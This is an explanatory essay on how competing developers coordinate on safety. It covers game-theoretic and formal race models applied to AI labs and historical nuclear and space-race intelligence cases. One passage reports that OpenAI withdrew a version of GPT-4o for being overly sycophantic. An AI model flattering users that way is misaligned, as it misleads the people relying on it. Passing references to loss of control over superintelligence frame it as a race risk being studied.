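# Coordination between competing technology developers: what the nuclear and space races show, and when it applies to AI labs

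## What is a technology race, and what can coordination change about it?

A technology race is a competition to develop a technology in which being first, or staying ahead, brings a large reward. Companies race for patents and customers, and states have raced for weapons and prestige. Some races have a finish line, such as the first landing on the Moon, while in others the competitors just try to stay ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that developing artificial intelligence (AI) may be a race without an end. All three worked at OpenAI, and their paper is an early account of how a race between companies could affect safety.

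Safety work takes time, so it can put a developer behind its competitors. Suppose that firms A and B are building the same kind of system. Each could release it in spring, or spend the summer testing it and fixing the worst faults, then release it in autumn. If A tests and B does not, B has the market to itself for half a year. If neither tests, both release in spring and neither gains a lead, but both products are more dangerous than if both firms had waited until autumn. This choice between putting effort into safety and putting it into speed is the safety-performance trade-off. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the same choice among states racing to field a dangerous military technology.

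How much a firm loses by being careful depends on how much it gains from speed. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but acknowledged that it may not exist, since latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its experience of the market. They thought the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, despite gaining from reaching the market early, is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI.

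Six years later, in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage argued that AI companies were already cutting corners. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage grants that some of this change may be because testers get faster with practice. But companies kept releasing models with faults they could easily have found, including a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it. The comparison is rough, but it fits the story of the two firms.

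### Two games that look alike

Whether A and B can get out of this depends on which outcome each firm likes best. In the first case, each firm most prefers to skip the tests while the other does them. The numbers rank the outcomes for A and then for B, and higher is better.

| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips tests | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, pursued game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping instead of 3 by testing, and if B skips, A gets 2 by skipping instead of 0 by testing. So A skips whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by testing. Learning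 for certain that B will test would not change A's choice, because A would still do better by skipping.

In the second case, the two highest payoffs switch places, so a firm does better when every firm is careful than when it is careless and finishes first. This might be because an accident with an untested system would ruin the firm that released it.

| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
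| A skips tests | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) retells the Rousseau story behind the name "stag hunt". If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Similarly, each firm would test if it were sure the other would too. Without that assurance, both may skip testing, although neither wants that outcome.

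Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B testing. In the assurance game, testing is worth 4*p* to A and skipping is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should test when *p* is above two thirds. Anything that raises A's confidence past that point, such as an inspection or a good record, solves the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, testing is worth 3*p* and skipping is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so testing is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The payoffs therefore have to change. A fine can change them, and so can repetition, because firms that expect to keep meeting can punish each other later for skipping tests now. Information then becomes useful, because a breach has to be detected before anyone can punish it.

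Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the first table's numbers to present the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task, and then argues against it. In that case for racing, the winner could dominate everyone else, so a country should race whatever its rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) counters that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, risks war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so a state that was sure its rival would hold back would prefer to hold back too. Its table values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and restraint alone at 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine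 chance that its rival will. The paper concludes that verification, meaning agreed checks on whether a party keeps its commitment, could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

Another example in the same paper is much harder to solve. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. So an assurance game can be easy to solve or close to hopeless, and much depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

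In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states whose circumstances determine which game they are in. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model, and the outcome depends mainly on how much a state fears losing control of the technology, how much the winner gains and how far ahead the leader is. If the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, they can be in an assurance game, and if they fear it more still, both pause without needing assurance that the other will. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard doesn't, because it sees a chance to overtake. Danger is also decisive in other formal models. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, firms always race if the risk of disaster is low enough.

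A company may also be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If this classification is right, AI companies should find it easier to agree on how to test than on how fast to advance capabilities.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race where an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. In the tests they had registered in advance, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to unsafe choices, and a player's taste for risk did not predict them either. When they later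 explored the data from the 338 people they analysed, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had done so in the round before. We can't use this finding to distinguish the two games, because copying an opponent's last move also makes sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing out of fear

A race can start even between parties who want only to be left alone. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind until everyone is worse off. This is the security dilemma, a term that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces to John Herz in 1950. Jervis gives the example of the British navy, which had to be large enough to keep shipping lanes open and so threatened any state with a coast or colonies. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia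 and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building after considering what would happen if Britain alone built a railway, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but it didn't consider the case in which neither did.

Uncertainty makes the dilemma worse, because a state that cannot tell what its rival is doing tends to assume the worst. Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, argues that AI is especially prone to this because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters rather than in weapons that can be counted, such as missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even the available measurements of what AI can do are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. These are problems of observability, meaning how well a competitor or outsider can tell what a developer has built and how fast it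 is advancing.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Cooperation, for Askell and colleagues, does not mean that companies stop competing. It means that each keeps its safety work at an acceptable level on the understanding that the others will too. They name five conditions that make this likelier, and each corresponds to a number in the example of the two firms:

- High trust: A thinks it probable that B will test (the probability *p*).
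- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both test (the 3 in the first table).
- Low exposure: A loses little if it tests and B does not (the 0).
- Low advantage: A gains little by skipping while B tests (the 4).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both skip (the 2).

Jervis listed the same five factors for states in 1978, and thought exposure, the fear of being exploited, drove the security dilemma most strongly. The American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb was partly about exposure. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, and supporters believed it did not.

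The conditions also affect one another. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 1.5 points for skipping the tests would reduce the payoff to 2.5 for a firm that skips alone and 0.5 for each firm if both skip. This makes it an assurance game, in which each firm should test if it thinks the other is more likely than not to test. With a fine above 2 points, testing is best whatever the rival does, so trust no longer matters. Somebody still has to catch firms that skip, which Askell and colleagues admit can be hard because safety work comes in degrees, agreements can be vague, and a company may fall short without deciding to.

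Two of the four main ways rivals can act on these conditions are shared norms and information sharing. A shared norm is a common expectation that nobody will take certain steps, whether or not a treaty says so. It makes the other side easier to predict, and a side that breaks it may face consequences. Information sharing means deliberately telling a rival about safety methods, incidents, holdings or plans. Knowledge of safety methods can make precautions easier to take, while knowledge of plans can build trust, or destroy it if the plans are alarming.

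Joint staging means taking a risky or costly step together, or in agreed stages where each side's next move depends on the other's last. It mainly limits each side's exposure, because a party that has taken only a small step loses little if the other does not follow. Jervis observed that a player who can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other does before choosing. The remaining way to coordinate is through a mediating body, a third party that establishes facts, carries proposals, inspects, or handles disputes between rivals. It is useful where each side would believe an outsider more readily than its rival, or would show an outsider what it hides from a competitor.

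### Two races, and how to tell whether coordination worked

The longest record of attempts at coordination between competing developers comes from two contests between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the nuclear race, the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States carried out the first full test of a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. The two governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and their first limits on long-range nuclear arms in 1972. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

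The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. The Soviets sent the first human into space in April 1961. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing the following month, and American astronauts landed there in July 1969. In July 1975, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

Treaties and handshakes accompanied both races, but they do not show that anybody slowed down. A mechanism reduced competition only if a party did less, or acted later or more safely, than it otherwise would have. Suppose A and B sign a pledge to test all summer. If A had planned a spring release and postponed it because of the pledge, the pledge reduced competition. If both had already hired the testers because their insurers insisted, the pledge changed nothing, though the two cases would look the same from outside. In the model by Roussel and colleagues,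 a signed moratorium likewise changes neither state's behavior when each fears catastrophe enough to pause on its own.

Nobody can rerun the past without the agreement, so evidence of its effect has to be indirect. It can come from plans and budgets made before the signing, and from what the parties went on doing in areas the agreement left out. An agreement that changes nothing at first may still restrain a party years later because, as Jervis stressed, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state content with the status quo may not stay content. The time to look for an effect is therefore when one side starts to want what it gave up.

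## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams can take bigger risks once they learn how capable their rivals are, and even once they learn how capable they are themselves. This is surprising if races are driven partly by fear of what the other side may be doing, since seeing each other's progress should then calm both sides. Later modellers kept much of the mechanism but found that the result holds only for some races.

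### Three states of knowledge

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team that gives up all safety therefore raises its score by one point. If *µ* is 10, teams usually differ by several points, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If *µ* is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a careful leader by giving up enough safety.

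A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival wins safely. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. A team that reduces its safety becomes more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has only made its own AI more dangerous. Winning at safety *s* is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more.

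If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*, for an expected gain of ε × *se*/*µ*. It also creates an expected loss of ε/*n*, because the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

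In the next case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win even if it is careful, so it has a lot to lose from an accident, while a weak team seldom wins and so is seldom harmed by its own recklessness. With two teams, cutting safety by ε adds an expected loss of ε × *x*/*µ*, since *x*/*µ* is the chance of being the stronger team. The cut also lets the team overtake rivals slightly stronger than itself. Stronger teams take more care, which brings the scores closer together and puts more rivals within reach. If *s′* is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the chance of winning goes up by ε/(*µ*(1 − *s′*)). Balancing that gain against the expected loss gives *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *n* teams, the divisor is 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even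 that team is weak.

If every team can see the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. When the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is large enough. When the gap is very small, the leader takes almost no precautions.

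### Two cases in which disclosure has opposite effects

Suppose two teams are racing, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. With no information, both teams are completely safe because *en* equals *µ*, so the risk of disaster is zero. With private information, a team's safety is *x*/2. The better of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a risk of *r* − *r*²/3, where *r* is *e*/*µ*, when *µ* is at least *e*. Here *r* is 1/2 and the risk is 5/12, so making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

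Halving both numbers gives *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1. With no information, the risk is still zero. With private information, safety is *x*/1.5 and the better of two draws averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 4/9 and the risk is 5/9. With public information, *r* is still 1/2 and the risk is still 5/12, so this time disclosure lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

The order reverses because the two risks depend on different ratios. Public risk depends on *µ*/*e*, which is 2 in both cases. Halving *µ* halves the typical gap, and halving *e* doubles the safety that a gap of a given size supports, so the changes cancel. Private risk depends on *µ*/(1 + *e*), which falls from 1 to 2/3. Halving *µ* makes every team half as capable, while halving enmity only reduces the divisor from 2 to 1.5. Lower enmity does little to make a weak team more careful when it cannot see its rival's progress, because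 the team still expects to lose and suffers from its own recklessness only on the rare occasions when it wins.

Changing one number at a time shows that lower enmity alone does not make disclosure helpful here.

| Enmity *e* | Capability range *µ* | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
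| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With *µ* at 2, disclosure is still harmful when enmity is 0.5. With *µ* at 1 and enmity at its maximum, it makes no difference. It helps in the last row, where enmity is lower and recklessness can make up for a large lack of ability. Armstrong and colleagues recognized this exception, although they write in their abstract, without qualification, that danger increases the more teams know.

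Secrecy makes the race much safer where capability matters most. With maximum enmity and *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% under private information and 9.7% under public information. Private information is dangerous only if every team happens to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as *µ* grows, whereas public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which is much more common. Extra competitors therefore always add danger under public information, but can reduce it slightly under private information because one of them is likely to be strong.

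Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it is hard to see how anyone could use that, because it requires teams not to know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was or which route would work. A developer that regularly tests its own models cannot return to that condition, but it can choose whether to show a rival the results. The comparison that matters for policy is therefore between private and public information.

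### How much a small lead is worth

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Real research involves luck, and the team that is slightly behind sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore gave two competing states a logistic contest function, which turns a lead in performance into a probability of winning. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

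Probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*<sub>A</sub> − *k*<sub>B</sub>)))

The number *m* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning whatever either does. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10, and 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

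Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects here. If states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from reducing safety and the leader has room to be careful. If they discover that they are close, each is tempted to give up some safety for an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high, so public information is safer than private information in a wide range of races, contrary to the 2013 warning. Keeping states ignorant of their own capability is still at least as safe as letting each know only its own.

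In the plotted example, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of about 6. That is a very decisive race, in which a state that dropped all its precautions would beat an equally capable state that kept all of its own 99.8% of the time. Even at the far extreme of decisiveness, secrecy does little to reduce the risk, at least with these values, since the 2013 formulas give a disaster risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

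Decisiveness matters so much under public information because it determines how much a state gains by cutting safety when the race is nearly tied. Suppose that two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. At *m* = 10 this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, which gives its rival a strong reason to cut safety too. At *m* = 1 the same cut adds only about two and a half percentage points, which is hardly worth a greater chance of disaster. When one state is cautious, the other then loses less by being cautious too. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck plays a larger part.

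Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while a technology is new and nobody knows which approach will work. They expect it to rise once developers are refining something that exists and can predict what extra effort will achieve. They think the wartime atomic bomb project went through this change as physicists narrowed down how much uranium a bomb would need. If they are right, disclosure helps most early and may become harmful near the end.

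It is unclear where AI falls on this scale. In a plain-language summary of their results, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI labs regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. They attributed this to uncertainty about how the technology would develop. That is possible, but a company may also pay for safety work because customers and regulators expect it, so the observation is weak evidence about decisiveness. AI development has since come to look more like refining a known method, which suggests a higher *m*. But if the race has no end, a small lead this year may win very little. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs.

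They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer that will never win can still run a dangerous test, and when the loser's carelessness counts too, the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, much as countries underinvest in cutting emissions that drift across borders.

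### When the laggard gambles

In the cases discussed so far, discovering a large gap makes the race safer because the laggard gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when the laggard does not give up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader's level, the laggard gambles by cutting corners on safety. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

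A simple calculation shows why. Suppose victory is worth 0, defeat −*e* and disaster −1, and a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of losing to its rival.

- With enmity at 0.8, waiting is worth −0.8 and rushing is worth −0.2 − (0.3 × 0.8) = −0.44. The laggard rushes.
- With enmity at 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and rushing is worth −0.26, so it waits.
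- With enmity back at 0.8 but only a 2% chance that rushing wins, rushing is worth about −0.82, and again it waits.

If the hostile, capable laggard in the first case catches up enough to have an even chance of winning with a properly tested system, waiting is worth −0.4 to it. That is better than the −0.44 it would get from gambling, so it stops gambling. The effect of disclosure on a laggard therefore depends on what it learns. It may take fewer risks if it learns that it has no hope of winning, but it can take more if it learns that it will lose by being patient and might just win by being rash.

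Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that making a technology safer can raise the risk of disaster. In the second case above, the laggard waits and causes no danger. Suppose a rival shares a safety method that cuts the chance of disaster from rushing from 20% to 10%, with the chance of winning unchanged. Rushing is then worth −0.1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = −0.18. That is better than waiting, so the laggard rushes, and its risk of causing a disaster rises from zero to 10%. They expect this kind of risk compensation when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If competitors already are, a safer design makes accidents less likely without encouraging them to take more risk.

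### An experiment with everything in view

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes close to the conditions under which openness looks worst in these models. Unsafe moves were faster and earned more immediately. Before each choice, participants could see their opponent's previous move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, however small the lead, and tied players split it.

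A player who won or tied could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a game, two players who were always safe would earn 59 each. In the 90% group, two who were always unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player in that group who made one unsafe move against an always-safe opponent would get slightly ahead and win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing everything, for expected earnings of 99.

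The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis, one about the level of risk and the other about players' taste for it. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group afterwards, when behaviour had not matched their original model. In their later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

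The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasizes. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first move. The response to the opponent was also smaller, and narrowly missed significance, in the preregistered type of regression, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were aggressive throughout.

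Every participant could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment has no comparison group in which those moves were hidden. It offers some evidence that recklessness can spread when players see it, but players who could see nothing might have assumed the worst and been at least as reckless. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the formal models a disaster hurts everyone. Hiding the opponent's position from half of the pairs would test the effect of secrecy directly and inexpensively.

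### Choosing what to reveal, and responding to it

The models described above assume that each side receives true information. Real developers decide what to disclose, and they can lie. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, hoping the United States would give up the contest, but the Americans built faster. A rival that cannot check a boast still has to guess, and its guess may be worse than before.

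*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers labs that cannot lie about their findings but can choose whether to disclose them. If a lab finds verifiable evidence that its own model has a dangerous capability, it can publish a warning so that defenders can protect themselves. But more advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival can also infer from the warning that the lab is probably ahead. The rival then has a reason to be more careful, because the danger is real, but also a reason to hurry, because it is probably behind.

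As an invented example, suppose that 60% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the lab is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1. Reporting a finding brings a benefit of 2.3, and the effort of preparing a report is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 on the same scale. In equilibrium, advanced labs report 8% of their findings and the others report 18%, because advanced labs have more to lose. The rival speeds up after half of all reports.

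A subsidy that raises the benefit of reporting to 3.45 increases those shares to 12% and 27%. The rival now speeds up after three quarters of warnings. Yet the chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab stays at 40%. An official who looked only at the number and quality of published warnings would therefore think the subsidy had worked and not notice that it had sped up the race.

According to Ding, voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall if a lab's only reward for reporting is a lower chance of a shared accident. Such a lab will report only when that protection outweighs the danger of a rival speeding up to catch it. If the lab has outside rewards for reporting, its warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the overall risk. Adding a confidential channel can also make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

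The one-shot models also leave out time, so competitors cannot respond to what they see by rewarding restraint or punishing a breach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until they choose to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ruins both lasts as long as either continues. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will notice if it stops and will follow. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

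Faster detection does not always help, though. Each firm would rather stop second, and the sooner it would learn that its rival had stopped, the less it loses by waiting. When firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, somewhat faster monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and that equilibrium returns only when monitoring becomes faster still.

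A firm in this setting needs to observe whether its rival is still advancing, which is different from how capable the rival is. The difference matters most for models that a company has built but not released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that firms see each other's internal progress only after a fixed delay. The firms may try pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, and each threatens to race if it catches the other breaking away. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. When the risk of disaster is low, even very prompt disclosure cannot sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high enough risk it survives any delay.

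The one-shot models also leave out bargaining. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping it than by racing. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Rivals who cannot tell how far apart they are would therefore struggle to know whether such a pact could work.

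## What happened when rivals could not see each other's progress?

The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one, but Germany was not doing so. In the late 1950s, it prepared for hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. It had a fairly good view of the Soviet Moon programme, and this may have made its own programme bolder. For almost two decades, it failed to see the size of the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was running in breach of a treaty. In the race models, a team that cannot see its rival's progress still knows how likely each level of progress is. The governments in these cases had to guess those probabilities too, and they often guessed badly.

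### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a weapon. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned of this in the United States, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did so in Britain. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015) that American fears peaked in mid-1942, just as the American project moved from studying whether a bomb was possible to trying to build one. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready.

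Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that equally good scientists with the same knowledge would have made the same choice, perhaps sooner. The assumption also supported the faster programme he wanted.

He was right about what the Germans knew but wrong about their decision. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in the same month. Albert Speer, who ran German arms production, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The materials and workers were also needed for other weapons. Germany kept a modest research project on reactors. Wellerstein notes that the Germans also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed.

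The Americans overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, and the Germans underestimated America's. If both had known the other's actual progress in 1942, the Americans would have had less reason to hurry and the Germans more, although shortages might have kept Germany out of the race anyway.

The Americans were slow to learn that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence, which had a spy inside Germany, concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Agents could follow Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, too easily for a serious secret project, and they saw no sign of the industry needed to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he would not treat the question as settled while reports suggested that Germany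 had enough raw material. In February, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.

The best evidence came from Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing troops, seized German laboratories, documents and scientists, and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. Groves seems not to have been convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had captured the remaining people and equipment.

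Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist who left. IEER, an American research institute on energy and the environment, reports that he left in December 1944 and was not free to discuss his departure with his colleagues. Germany was one reason he left. He also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which, according to the Nuclear Museum, Groves said the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

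The Manhattan Project continued partly because its purpose had changed. Officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target as early as May 1943, but David Hawkins, the laboratory's historian, told IEER that the scientists had no idea of this. People at Los Alamos knew that Japan could not build a bomb, but CERN Courier notes that few of them asked whether they should carry on. They were rushing to finish the weapons. Groves had also set a standard of proof for ruling out a German bomb that probably only Germany's defeat could meet. Wellerstein observes that the prospect of a German bomb was so unacceptable that even a remote chance of one could justify almost anything.

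The Bulletin article accepts that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. It argues that better intelligence at the time could have reduced the need for the project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, and could also have delayed the Soviet bomb, which drew on stolen American secrets. That is plausible for 1942, before the United States had committed to production, but much less so for later years, because reassuring intelligence did arrive from the end of 1943 and the project did not slow down.

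### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik with a version of the same rocket in October. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to an internal history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

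US intelligence analysts had few sightings of Soviet missiles, so they reasoned partly from what the Soviets would need. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a secret February 1960 estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, US intelligence agencies calculated how many missiles it would take to damage American bomber and missile bases, then judged how much of such a force Soviet leaders would want. They expected the Soviets to have between 140 and 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force thought the Soviets were aiming for decisive superiority, and expected far more in later years.

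| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of the threat, since it would operate the American missiles built in response. Bird and Bird point out that the Army and Navy, which had less to gain, made lower estimates. But self-interest cannot fully explain the overestimates, because even the lowest estimates were too high.

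In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. A memorandum from early September, later published by the Office of the Historian, called this "probably too high". Later that month, the agencies lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model.

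The true number may have been even lower. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the supposed gap, later remembered the 1961 estimate as exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about forty American ones. The September estimate does not give that figure, and its range allowed for sites the Americans had not found. But later photographs are consistent with Ellsberg's number. The CIA (1962) had seen operational first-generation sites only at Plesetsk, each with a single launch pad, and NPIC (1964), the centre that interpreted the photographs, counted four such sites there.

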